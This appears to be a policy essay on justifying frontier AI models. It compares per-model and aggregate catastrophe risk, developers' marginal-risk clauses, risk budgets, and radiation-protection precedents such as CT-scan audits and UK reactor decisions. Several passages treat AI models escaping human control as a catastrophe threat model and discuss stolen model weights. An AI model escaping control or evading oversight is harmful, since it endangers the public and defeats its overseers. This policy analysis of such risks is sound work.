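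If each run carries a 1 per cent risk, the total risk is about 10 per cent for ten runs and about 39 per cent for fifty. To keep the total for fifty runs under 1 per cent, the regulator has to hold each run to about 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. If ten developers each released 30 models in a year, the limit for each model would be about one in 30,000. The acceptable risk for one model depends on how many others there will be, but an official reviewing a single application has no particular reason to consider that number.

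A large total risk isn't necessarily too much, because the benefits add up too. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, a run with a 1 per cent chance of causing one has an expected harm of 10 units. A regulator who weighs harm against benefit will approve the run only if it brings more than 10 units of benefit. Fifty such runs bring more than 500 units of benefit if all goes well, against an expected harm of about 395.

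The total risk becomes a problem if the regulator approves every model with a risk below 1 per cent without considering its benefits. It is also a problem for anyone who thinks some risks are too large for any benefit to justify. Many people who would accept a small chance of disaster for better medicine would refuse a 39 per cent chance of killing most of humanity, however good the medicine.

### When runs share flaws or lessons

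Real training runs aren't independent. Suppose all fifty models rely on the same type of containment, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance that it has a fatal flaw. Then either all of them fail or none do, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 per cent. If each model's own risk stays the same, shared flaws make at least one catastrophe less likely than independent flaws would.

The drawback of a shared flaw is that the models fail together. The expected number of failures is 0.5 whether the fifty models fail independently or share a flaw, but a shared flaw creates a 1 per cent chance that all fifty fail. That matters a great deal if the world could recover from one escaped model but not from fifty at once, though it makes no difference if one failure would end civilisation.

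Developers can also learn from early models. If the first run has a risk of 1 per cent and each later run is a tenth less risky than the one before, the total risk over fifty runs is about 9.5 per cent, and it would stay below 10 per cent however many runs followed. This is a good argument for deciding one model at a time, since some lessons come only from building. For example, OpenAI learned a lot from the Hugging Face incident.

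A record without incidents is less informative. Fifty safe runs are weak evidence that the risk per run is as low as 0.02 per cent, because even if it were 6 per cent, there would be a nearly 5 per cent chance of no catastrophe in fifty runs. Later models are also more capable, which may raise the risk faster than lessons from earlier runs lower it.

| Assumption about fifty runs, the first at 1 per cent | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
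|---|---|
| Independent, same risk each time | 39% |
| Half of each run's risk comes from one shared flaw | 23% |
| All of the risk comes from one shared flaw | 1% |
| Each run is 10 per cent less risky than the last | 9.5% |
| Each run is 5 per cent riskier than the last | 88% |

Amodei considers it a mistake to picture AI development as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change the probability. He is right that they do, but the sum can use a different p for each run. The total stays low only if every developer makes good choices. If 49 runs carried no risk and one careless company's run carried a 1 per cent risk, the total would be 1 per cent.

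### Which world to compare with

To judge what a model adds, a regulator needs a baseline, the world without that model. Suppose companies A and B each want to build one. The expected harm is 0 if neither builds, 10 if one does and 11 if both do. Harm might grow like this if the danger is a new kind of cyberattack, because once one model on sale can carry it out, a second adds little to what attackers can do. Each model also brings a benefit of 2.

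| Who builds | Expected harm | Benefit | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One company | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Both | 11 | 4 | −7 |

Company A points out that company B is building a model anyway. Compared with a world where only B builds, A's model adds 1 unit of harm and 2 of benefit, so the regulator approves it. B makes the same argument about A, and the regulator approves its model too. Together the two models cause 11 units of harm and bring 4 of benefit, but the regulator counted only 1 unit of harm in each decision and left out the other 9.

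Each file is correct when taken alone. If B will build regardless of what the regulator does, perhaps because it is in another country, then refusing A worsens the result from −7 to −8. But a regulator that could have refused both should have compared building both with building neither, and refused both.

Even companies that cared only about the public good could get stuck here. If B holds back, A does best to hold back too, because 0 is better than −8. If B builds, A does best to build, because −7 is better than −8. So once both are building, neither can improve things by stopping alone, although both would prefer that neither built. A promise to hold back if the other does would solve this, provided each company could check on the other. Profit makes the problem harder to solve, because a company keeps much of the benefit from its model and bears little of the harm.

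The example depends on the second model adding much less harm than the first. If each model had an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the second would add 0.99 percentage points to the chance that at least one escapes, almost as much as the first. "Our rivals already sell this" is therefore a much better argument for the risk that a model helps with a known type of attack than for the risk that a company can't control its own new model.

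Amodei applies such a baseline to his whole company. His founding idea was that AI would be less dangerous with a careful Anthropic in the industry than without one. He includes the company's effect on rivals, which the example leaves out. If A's good practices spread to B and cut their joint harm from 11 to 7, the result with both building would be −3. That is far better than B building alone, but still worse than neither company building. Amodei would not accept the comparison with neither building, because he considers a halt both infeasible and undesirable.

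### What companies allow themselves

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, says the company dropped this commitment because, if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

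The policy now lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by "marginal risk analysis", which means arguing that the risks from its own systems are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". This argument depends heavily on the other risks being unavoidable. In the example, neither A nor B can avoid the other's model, but a regulator with power over both could prevent either one.

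Anthropic has set conditions on its own use of the marginal argument. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and still relies partly on that argument, it must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally approve a risk report. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

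Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk others have already created. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz uses the phrase "you should see the other guy" to sum up the excuse that a developer's own models add little.

An appendix to the policy contains promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and clearly no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers the case where one serious competitor is careless, which is when the marginal argument is most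 tempting. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases but doesn't commit to it.

"Highly capable" here means that a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic determined it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that this model did not meet it. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card covers a single model while the filing covers the direction of the company's research. A regulator who reviewed only Mythos 5.2 would have missed the more important finding, that Anthropic had met the threshold.

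The marginal risk section of OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements for a type of capability if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability of that type without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

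Two companies that both followed this rule couldn't lower each other's standards, since neither could go below the other. But a careless company that didn't follow it could still lead both to drop to just above its own level. The rule also requires comparing each change with the risk at the time. If a 5 per cent increase didn't count as meaningful, twenty in a row would multiply the risk by about 2.7.

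When OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release, they consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI's framework doesn't specify whether a high baseline should make the advisers stricter or more lenient.

In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Three months later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause on rivals may change.

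### A limit on the total

In ICRP's radiation protection system, a dose limit applies to the total dose a person receives from regulated sources, across all the practices that governments have already found justified. A dose constraint applies to the dose from one source, such as a power station. A practice that is well worth its risk must still stay within both.

ICRP's limit on radiation dose for members of the public is 1 millisievert a year. Suppose three plants stand near a village, and the regulator sets a constraint of 0.3 millisieverts a year for each. A villager then receives at most 0.9 millisieverts a year from the three. A fourth plant with the same constraint would raise the possible total to 1.2, so the regulator would have to tighten the constraints or turn the plant down, however useful its electricity was.

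Under a limit on the total dose, the owner of the fourth plant can't argue that the villagers are getting 0.9 millisieverts anyway and would hardly notice a bit more. Other people's contributions are then a reason to allow the plant less, whereas in a marginal risk analysis they would be a reason to allow it more.

ICRP doesn't count natural background radiation or a patient's medical exposure towards the dose limit, and it sets no dose constraints for patients either. If each of twenty CT scans carried a one in a thousand risk of cancer, the top of ICRP's range for a single examination, together they would carry a risk of about 2 per cent, and no dose limit would prevent the twentieth. But someone who never uses frontier AI and could die in a catastrophe it caused is much more like the villager than the patient, because the patient at least gets a diagnosis from the scans.

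### What a risk budget might look like

The nearest equivalent for AI would be a risk budget, a maximum total chance of catastrophe from all developers' models over a set period. Each approval would use up part of it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be, whereas capability and compute thresholds are only proxies for risk. For example, a risk threshold might forbid an AI system from raising the likelihood of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

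A threshold for each system doesn't limit the total risk, though. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. If airlines flew 50 million hours a year, a failure with that probability would happen about once in 20 years. If they flew twice as much, it would happen about once in ten years, even though every aircraft still met the standard. Countries can tolerate that because they recover from air crashes, but they might not recover from the worst AI catastrophes, so the total risk from AI would need its own limit.

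Suppose a government accepts a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years. It could give each of five developers a share of 0.15 per cent, which would work much like a dose constraint, and keep 0.25 per cent for newcomers and mistakes. A company could use its share for one risky run or several safer ones. The regulator would approve a run only if it was worth its risk and fitted within what remained of the company's share.

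Without fixed shares of such a budget, companies might rush to start their riskiest runs before others used up the total. A budget that reset every five years would still allow a total risk of nearly 10 per cent over fifty years. A model would stop using up the budget once its developer deleted it, but a published model could continue to do so for as long as people had copies.

Foreign models are even harder to account for. If American officials left Chinese models out of the risk budget, as if they were background radiation, they would again be assuming that other people's risks are unavoidable. If they counted them, Chinese developers could use up the whole budget. Only an international budget would avoid this choice.

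Limits on pace, such as a cap on the growth of compute, also help limit the total risk without requiring anyone to estimate a probability.

### Whether anyone can estimate the numbers

One objection to adding up the risks is that nobody knows the risk of each run. Koessler and colleagues agree that AI risk estimates are still highly unreliable. Aircraft engineers can test parts thousands of times and learn from millions of flights, but nobody can build 5,000 frontier models to see whether one causes a catastrophe. If one assessor put the risk of each run at 0.002 per cent and another at 0.2 per cent, their totals for fifty independent runs would be 0.1 per cent and 9.5 per cent. Koessler and colleagues also warn that companies would have a strong incentive to produce low estimates.

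Developers mostly describe these risks in words. The headings of Anthropic's August risk report include "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but judges that the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Fifty verdicts of "low" can't be added up unless the word is given a number. If it means 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of fifty independent risks occurs is 39 per cent, and if it means 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 5 per cent.

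Koessler and colleagues reply that a risk threshold can be useful without being used to decide individual cases. They propose that companies or, ideally, regulators first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and use the result to help set capability thresholds and the accompanying safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on the capability thresholds, which are easier to test. American nuclear regulators also use risk thresholds to work out what safety measures are adequate.

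Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that a model without safeguards would raise each group's chance of success by half a percentage point. The model would add roughly 10 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. Safeguards that stop nine groups in ten would cut this to about 1 point. If the government will accept only 0.1 points, the safeguards must stop 99 groups in 100. Each input could be badly wrong, but the calculation gives developers a target for the safeguards and shows which inputs to study first. If the government wanted ten similar models to add no more than 0.1 points in total, each model's safeguards would have to stop about 999 groups in 1,000, unless the models all helped the same groups.

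The objection counts at least as much against approving models one at a time. A regulator who can't tell a 1 per cent risk per model from a 0.02 per cent risk can't tell whether fifty approvals carry a combined risk of 39 per cent or 1 per cent. Leaving the numbers out doesn't reduce the total risk. People who think the risk is negligible will answer that a government shouldn't give up large benefits because of a figure nobody can support, and they have a point if the benefits of the next model are much clearer than its dangers.

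A government that can't estimate p, the risk from each run, can still limit how many high-risk runs it allows. Cutting fifty independent runs to ten reduces the total risk from 39 to 10 per cent if each run carries a 1 per cent risk, and from 1 to 0.2 per cent if each carries 0.02 per cent. Both are reductions of at least three-quarters. The reduction would be smaller if companies responded by making each of the ten runs larger and more dangerous, so the government would have to limit their size as well.

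## How broad and narrow approvals have worked in radiation protection

Radiation protection has a record of both broad and narrow decisions. Hospitals keep doctors' requests for scans, so auditors can check how well decisions about individual patients turn out. British ministers have had to decide how many kinds of nuclear reactor one generic approval should cover. English judges have ruled on when the government must justify a plant and which costs it must count.

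### How many scans met the guidelines

EU-JUST-CT, a project funded by the European Commission and led by the European Society of Radiology, ran from 2021 to 2024 and audited CT scans in seven countries. Singer, Saban and colleagues (2024) report in *Computed tomography referral guidelines adherence in Europe* that it examined 6,734 requests from 125 centres. The requests were consecutive, came from one or two working days in 2022, and were for scans that had already taken place.

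Two radiologists from another part of the same country judged each request independently. They looked up the patient's problem in the ESR iGuide, a computerised set of referral guidelines covering more than 2,300 clinical situations. The iGuide scores each possible examination from 1 to 9. A scan scoring 7 or more counted as fully appropriate, 4 to 6 as partially appropriate, and anything lower as inappropriate. If the two radiologists disagreed, one of the project's lead radiologists decided.

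About 75 per cent of the scans that could be scored were fully appropriate, 17 per cent were partially appropriate and 8 per cent were inappropriate. Another 633 couldn't be scored, mostly because the referring doctor had given too little clinical information. Singer and colleagues argue that nobody can justify a scan without knowing the reason for it. If those 633 count as failures, the share of fully appropriate scans falls to 68 per cent.

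| Country | Scans scored | Fully appropriate | Fully appropriate, if unscored scans count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 922 | 86% | 84% |
| Slovenia | 749 | 79% | 59% |
| Finland | 720 | 79% | 79% |
| Belgium | 974 | 76% | 76% |
| Hungary | 921 | 76% | 69% |
| Estonia | 946 | 68% | 65% |
| Greece | 667 | 58% | 45% |

The last column is too harsh on Slovenia, where some of the unscored requests did give a reason but the iGuide didn't cover it.

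Other audits have found similar or worse results. Singer and colleagues cite rates of 61 per cent in Luxembourg and 63 per cent in Sweden. The European Commission's final project report, *European co-ordinated action on improving justification of computed tomography* (2024), notes that earlier studies found 20 to 40 per cent of CT scans unjustified overall, and more than 70 per cent for some procedures.

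These audits measure whether a scan agreed with the guidelines, which isn't quite the same as whether it was right for the patient. A doctor may have a good reason to depart from a guideline, and individual decisions exist largely to allow for that. Brkljačić, Karoussou-Schreiner and colleagues (2024), in *Workshop Proceedings*, also record a concern that doctors sometimes explain a case to the radiologist by telephone, so the written request makes the decision look worse than it was. The iGuide also lacked entries for COVID-19 and for the follow-up of some cancers. The auditors reached opposite conclusions on 3 per cent of requests in Estonia and Finland and on 14 per cent in Greece.

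The true failure rate could therefore be well below a quarter. But even if half of the scans that fell short had a good reason that nobody wrote down, one in eight of all scans would still have been unjustified or only partly justified.

### What the doctors refused

None of this tells us how many bad scans the individual decision prevents, because the auditors saw only scans that went ahead.

Suppose radiologists at one hospital receive 1,000 scan requests, of which 600 are appropriate. They refuse 200 of the other 400, so 800 scans go ahead and 75 per cent of those are appropriate. A second hospital receives 1,000 requests, of which 750 are appropriate, and refuses none. An auditor who looks only at completed scans will give both hospitals the same score, even though only the first prevented any inappropriate scans.

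The project also sent the centres a questionnaire. Of the 70 that replied, 50 said they fully assess whether a request is appropriate before the scan, and 45 said they fully reject inappropriate requests, so there is probably some filtering. But the centres' descriptions of their procedures are a poor guide to the results. Ten of the 12 Greek centres that replied said they assess every request fully, yet Greece had the worst score of the seven countries.

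EU law has for years required CT scans to be justified in advance, but in many places this may not happen as the law intends. *Justification of CT practices across Europe* (Foley, Bly and colleagues, 2022) surveyed radiation authorities and radiology societies in 30 countries. Only 47 per cent of the 51 respondents said that a medical practitioner justifies individual CT scans in advance.

### Why unjustified scans go ahead

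One reason is that the doctors who request scans seldom consult the guidelines. Nearly every country has them, but only 13 per cent of respondents to the 30-country survey thought that doctors used them daily. In Belgium, eight of the 11 centres that replied to the project's questionnaire had guidelines, and only one reported that referring doctors used them routinely. Fifty-three per cent of the scans requested by Belgian family doctors were fully appropriate, compared with 80 per cent of those requested by specialists.

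Radiologists also lack information. An official from Luxembourg told the project's workshop that doctors there still sent requests on paper and that radiologists often couldn't see a patient's earlier images or records. She also described public pressure for quick, easy access to scans.

Money may matter too. In Greece, 50 per cent of scans in private centres were fully appropriate, compared with 72 per cent in public ones. Private centres also had lower rates in Belgium, Estonia and Slovenia. Singer and colleagues suggest that private centres may approve scans for fear of losing patients. Denmark and Finland showed no significant gap, but their samples included only about ten private scans each.

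Sometimes the better test isn't available. When auditors scored a CT scan below 7, they usually found that another examination would have suited the patient better, often magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Only seven of the 12 Greek centres that replied had an MRI scanner. A doctor who can't get an MRI scan this week may reasonably order a CT scan today, even if the guidelines recommend MRI.

The European Commission's report recommends building the guidelines into the software that doctors use to request scans, so that doctors have to consult the guidelines. The evidence for this is thin. Singer and colleagues say that research on how such tools perform across whole countries has been limited, and comparing the seven countries doesn't show whether the tools help. Three of the five Danish centres that replied had guidelines in their software, and Denmark came first. But only seven of 20 Slovenian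 centres had full guidelines in any form, and Slovenia did as well as Finland on the scans that auditors could score.

The report links a country's efforts to its results, and names Belgium, Denmark and Finland as countries that have worked hard on justification. The link is plausible, but seven countries are too few to separate the effect of those efforts from the effects of differences in equipment, record-keeping and the number of private clinics.

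### Auditing decisions about AI models

A regulator that approved frontier models one at a time would have some advantages over a radiologist. Several of the Belgian hospitals perform around 40,000 CT scans a year, or roughly 110 a day, so nobody there can spend long on an ordinary request, whereas an AI regulator would have weeks for each model. The regulator could also refuse to consider an application until the developer had supplied all the evidence. That would avoid the most basic failure the audits found, in which hundreds of scans went ahead without an adequate reason on the form.

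Commercial pressure would probably be worse in AI. If a developer chooses and pays the organisation that tests its models, a strict tester risks losing the work, much as a strict private clinic may lose patients. A regulator could instead assign testers to developers and pay the testers from a common fund.

The harder problem is checking whether approvals were correct. Radiologists have seen the same kinds of patient many times, and professional bodies have agreed which examination suits each one, so auditors can check CT scans against those guidelines. No such guidelines exist for frontier models, so if two teams of evaluators disagreed about whether a regulator should have approved a model, they would have no accepted way to settle it. A regulator might make the wrong decision on a quarter of models, and nobody could show it unless something went badly wrong.

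It could still prepare for an audit by keeping a full record of its refusals and of any changes developers made to win approval. Independent reviewers could then re-examine a sample of old decisions without knowing the outcomes. If the reviewers often disagreed with each other, that would at least show how much each decision depended on who made it.

The audits show only that people don't always follow a general rule, not that generic approval is the better method. European radiologists have access to published guidelines and a legal duty to decide on each patient, yet many scans still don't match the guidelines. A rule that companies may train a certain kind of model only under certain conditions would need regular checks for the same reason.

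Belgium reported having no national system for generic justification, yet its scans scored about average. This is only weak evidence against generic decisions, because Belgian hospitals still had referral guidelines.

### One reactor design as a class of its own

Outside medicine, Britain has had more trouble with how broadly to define its classes. In March 2026 the environment secretary decided that a small nuclear reactor designed by Rolls-Royce was justified. The UK government's *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification* defines the class as power generation with low-enriched uranium dioxide fuel in a reactor that uses ordinary water both as a coolant and to slow down neutrons, "currently known as the RR SMR designed by Rolls-Royce SMR Limited". Nearly everything before the name would describe most of the world's power reactors, but the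 name narrows the class to one company's product.

The Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, had applied in July 2024 and sent further information in January and May 2025. A public consultation that autumn covered whether the class was new, whether its definition was suitable, and whether the application contained enough information. It drew 50 responses, 40 of them from individuals.

Just over half the respondents agreed that the class was new. About a fifth thought it already existed, and a similar share were unsure. Many of the doubters pointed out that the Rolls-Royce design is a pressurised water reactor, a type Britain already has. The government answered that no small modular reactor was operating in the country and that the design differed from the large reactors ministers had justified before. Some respondents also noted that the Rolls-Royce reactor isn't especially small.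 It produces 470 megawatts, while many other designs sold as small modular reactors produce up to about 300.

Seventy per cent thought the definition suitable. A few wanted a narrower one that specified the site, or whether the cooling water would come from the sea or a river. The government refused because other regulators assess local effects later. It also judged the class rather than a particular number of reactors, although it could consider whether building many would change the balance of benefits and harms.

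It had expected to consult again on the proposed decision but did not, because it considered the evidence strong enough. Ministers then needed Parliament to approve regulations putting the decision into effect. Committees in both Houses debated them on 7 July 2026, two years after the application, according to the UK Parliament's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026).

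The Lords mostly debated what the decision would not do. Hansard's *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) records the minister's explanation that the decision was generic, applied to no particular site and authorised nobody to build or run a reactor. Baroness Grender supported the regulations but said they did not authorise "a single spade in the ground". When asked about the price of the electricity, the minister said the government considers cost-effectiveness separately.

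This was effectively an individual decision because it covered one design from one company, although it left the safety of any actual reactor to others. Earlier applications worked the same way. NEI Magazine's *Rolls-Royce SMR gains justification* mentions separate applications for Hitachi's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor and the AP1000. Nobody has built either reactor in Britain, so much of that work has brought no benefit so far.

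If an AI regulator defined each class by the name of a model, it would likewise have to make a separate decision for every product. It would also have to decide when a retrained model counts as a new one.

This pace would be too slow for AI. Twenty months passed between the Rolls-Royce application and the decision. At METR's latest estimate of the doubling time, the length of software tasks that AI models can complete would grow almost fifty-fold in that period.

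The low turnout is also discouraging, because a generic decision is supposed to be the public's chance to say whether an activity is worth its risks. Only 50 people and organisations responded. A proposal to approve or forbid a whole class of frontier AI would surely attract far more interest, but a long series of consultations on individual models might not.

### One decision for all light water reactors

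Government advisers had proposed justifying groups of reactor technologies instead of single designs. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent group led by the economist John Fingleton, went further in its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, recommending that a reactor's later approvals count as its justification. This would have removed the separate justification decision.

The UK government agreed that the existing process cost too much but chose another solution. Its *Building our nuclear nation*, published on 13 March 2026, promised to seek a single determination that all light water reactors are justified. These reactors use ordinary water to cool the reactor and slow down neutrons, and they include the Rolls-Royce, Hitachi and AP1000 designs. Great British Energy – Nuclear, a state-owned company, would help submit the application within six months. Ministers would then use the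 experience to simplify the process for other kinds of reactor, and would consider changing the law if that didn't work.

In the same month, the government treated one light water reactor as a class of its own and announced a plan to treat all such reactors as a single class. The law allows this, since ministers can justify a narrow class first and a wider one later. But the two positions suggest that the separate decision on the Rolls-Royce design was not essential.

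The six months ended in mid-September. There seem to be no press reports that anyone has submitted the application, let alone that ministers have decided it. A delay would fit the rest of the programme. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only ten of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations.

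The case for the wide class is strong. Light water reactors share a fuel, a coolant and the main ways they can fail, and engineers have run hundreds of them for decades. Each design and site will also be inspected in detail later. If a weakness in one design is missed in the generic decision, inspectors still have a good chance of finding it before the reactor starts up.

AI has no class that works as well. A class of all transformer language models, the obvious technical equivalent, would group a harmless model from 2019 with GPT-6 Astra. Transformers may share almost nothing except their mathematics, so they need not have similar dangers the way light water reactors with the same core design do. One decision could sensibly cover a whole class of AI models only if the class had limits on ability, access or use.

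Most countries also lack later stages of approval for frontier AI. A British minister can safely approve light water reactors in general because that decision doesn't allow anyone to build one. If a government approved a class of frontier models today, developers in most countries could start training one without any further approval. The wider the class, the more the government needs a second check on each project.

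The Taskforce's idea of letting later approvals stand in for justification would carry a particular risk for AI. Safety regulators ask whether a plant is safe enough, which is a different question from whether its benefits outweigh its harms. The UK government acknowledges that its nuclear safety regulator can't currently consider the wider social benefits of nuclear power, and it plans to change the law so that the regulator can. If an AI evaluator's approval counted as justification, a model could pass every safety test without anyone having asked whether it was worth building, which is the most important question about a model with a small but real chance of causing a catastrophe.

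Generic approval also doesn't oblige every region to go ahead. The justification decision covers the whole United Kingdom, but planning is devolved, and the Scottish government opposes new nuclear power stations that use current technology. National approval of a class of AI models could likewise leave a state or region free to refuse the data centres.

### THORP and the timing of justification

Two court cases about Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, dealt with plants that the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels had built before the government decided whether they were justified.

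The first plant was THORP, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant, which separated plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. By 1993 the building was finished, and the company needed authorisation to release radioactive waste into the sea and the air. When ministers allowed the authorisations, Greenpeace and Lancashire County Council challenged the decision in the High Court. The government argued that European law did not oblige it to justify the plant's operation at that point.

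In March 1994 Mr Justice Potts ruled that it did. The challengers still lost, because he found that ministers had weighed the plant's benefits against its harms, even though they believed the law did not require it. THORP opened that year.

The ruling in effect tied justification to the permission for a single plant, until the 2004 Regulations separated the two. For those ten years, the unit of decision in British nuclear law depended heavily on a judge's reading of a European directive.

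A legislature that wanted frontier AI to be justified could avoid this by stating in the law what each decision covers and when the government must make it. If the law required only that "AI development" do more good than harm, a court would have to work out whether that meant the industry, a company or a training run, and it might not get the case until the model was finished. The law should also specify what counts as a decision. Otherwise ministers could defend an approval by pointing to an analysis they had made for another purpose, as they successfully did with THORP.

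AI would be harder to regulate in one respect. THORP couldn't operate without releasing some waste, so the authorisation was a natural point at which to make the decision. A frontier model has several such points, including the start of training, first use by staff and public release, and a court could infer little about the others from approval at one of them.

### The MOX plant and money already spent

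The second plant made mixed oxide (MOX) fuel from plutonium and uranium. British Nuclear Fuels had spent about £470 million building it by the time ministers decided, in October 2001, that manufacturing the fuel was justified. The ministers' consultants had estimated that running the plant would bring a net economic benefit of about £216 million, excluding construction costs.

Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace argued in court that ministers should have included the cost of building the plant, which would have produced a loss of about £254 million. The High Court ruled against them in November and the Court of Appeal in December. Keeping the plant shut would not recover the construction money, so ministers were entitled to ignore it.

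This is correct as economics, but the result depended on where the activity being judged began. If ministers had judged building and running the plant as one project, before construction, they would have had to count the £470 million. Instead they judged only the manufacture of fuel in a finished plant, which left out the largest cost. British law covers what follows the start of a practice, such as waste and dismantling, but in this case it let the government ignore the earlier cost of construction.

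The forecast also proved far too optimistic. The company designed the plant to make 120 tonnes of fuel a year, but the plant made less than 15 tonnes in total before it closed in 2011. Ministers had to rely on estimates of future sales, and the company that wanted to open the plant had a strong incentive to be optimistic about them. A regulator deciding on a finished AI model would face the same problem, because the developer would supply most of the evidence about the model's benefits.

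Britain now treats justification as an early step. Ministers approved the Rolls-Royce design before anyone had started building it. Even an AI regulator that decided only on finished models could require companies to state the expected benefits before training, and later check whether the companies had raised those estimates.

The reasoning in the MOX ruling applies less well to harm than to money already spent. Keeping the plant closed would have prevented nearly all the radiation it could cause. A finished AI model can do damage before release, and a regulator following the ruling would leave that damage out of the calculation. If thieves had copied a model's weights, the regulator would count only the extra harm from release, which might be small. The more carelessly a company had guarded its model, the more easily it could justify releasing it. A regulator could remove this advantage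 by making good security a condition of approval, whatever the rest of the calculation showed.
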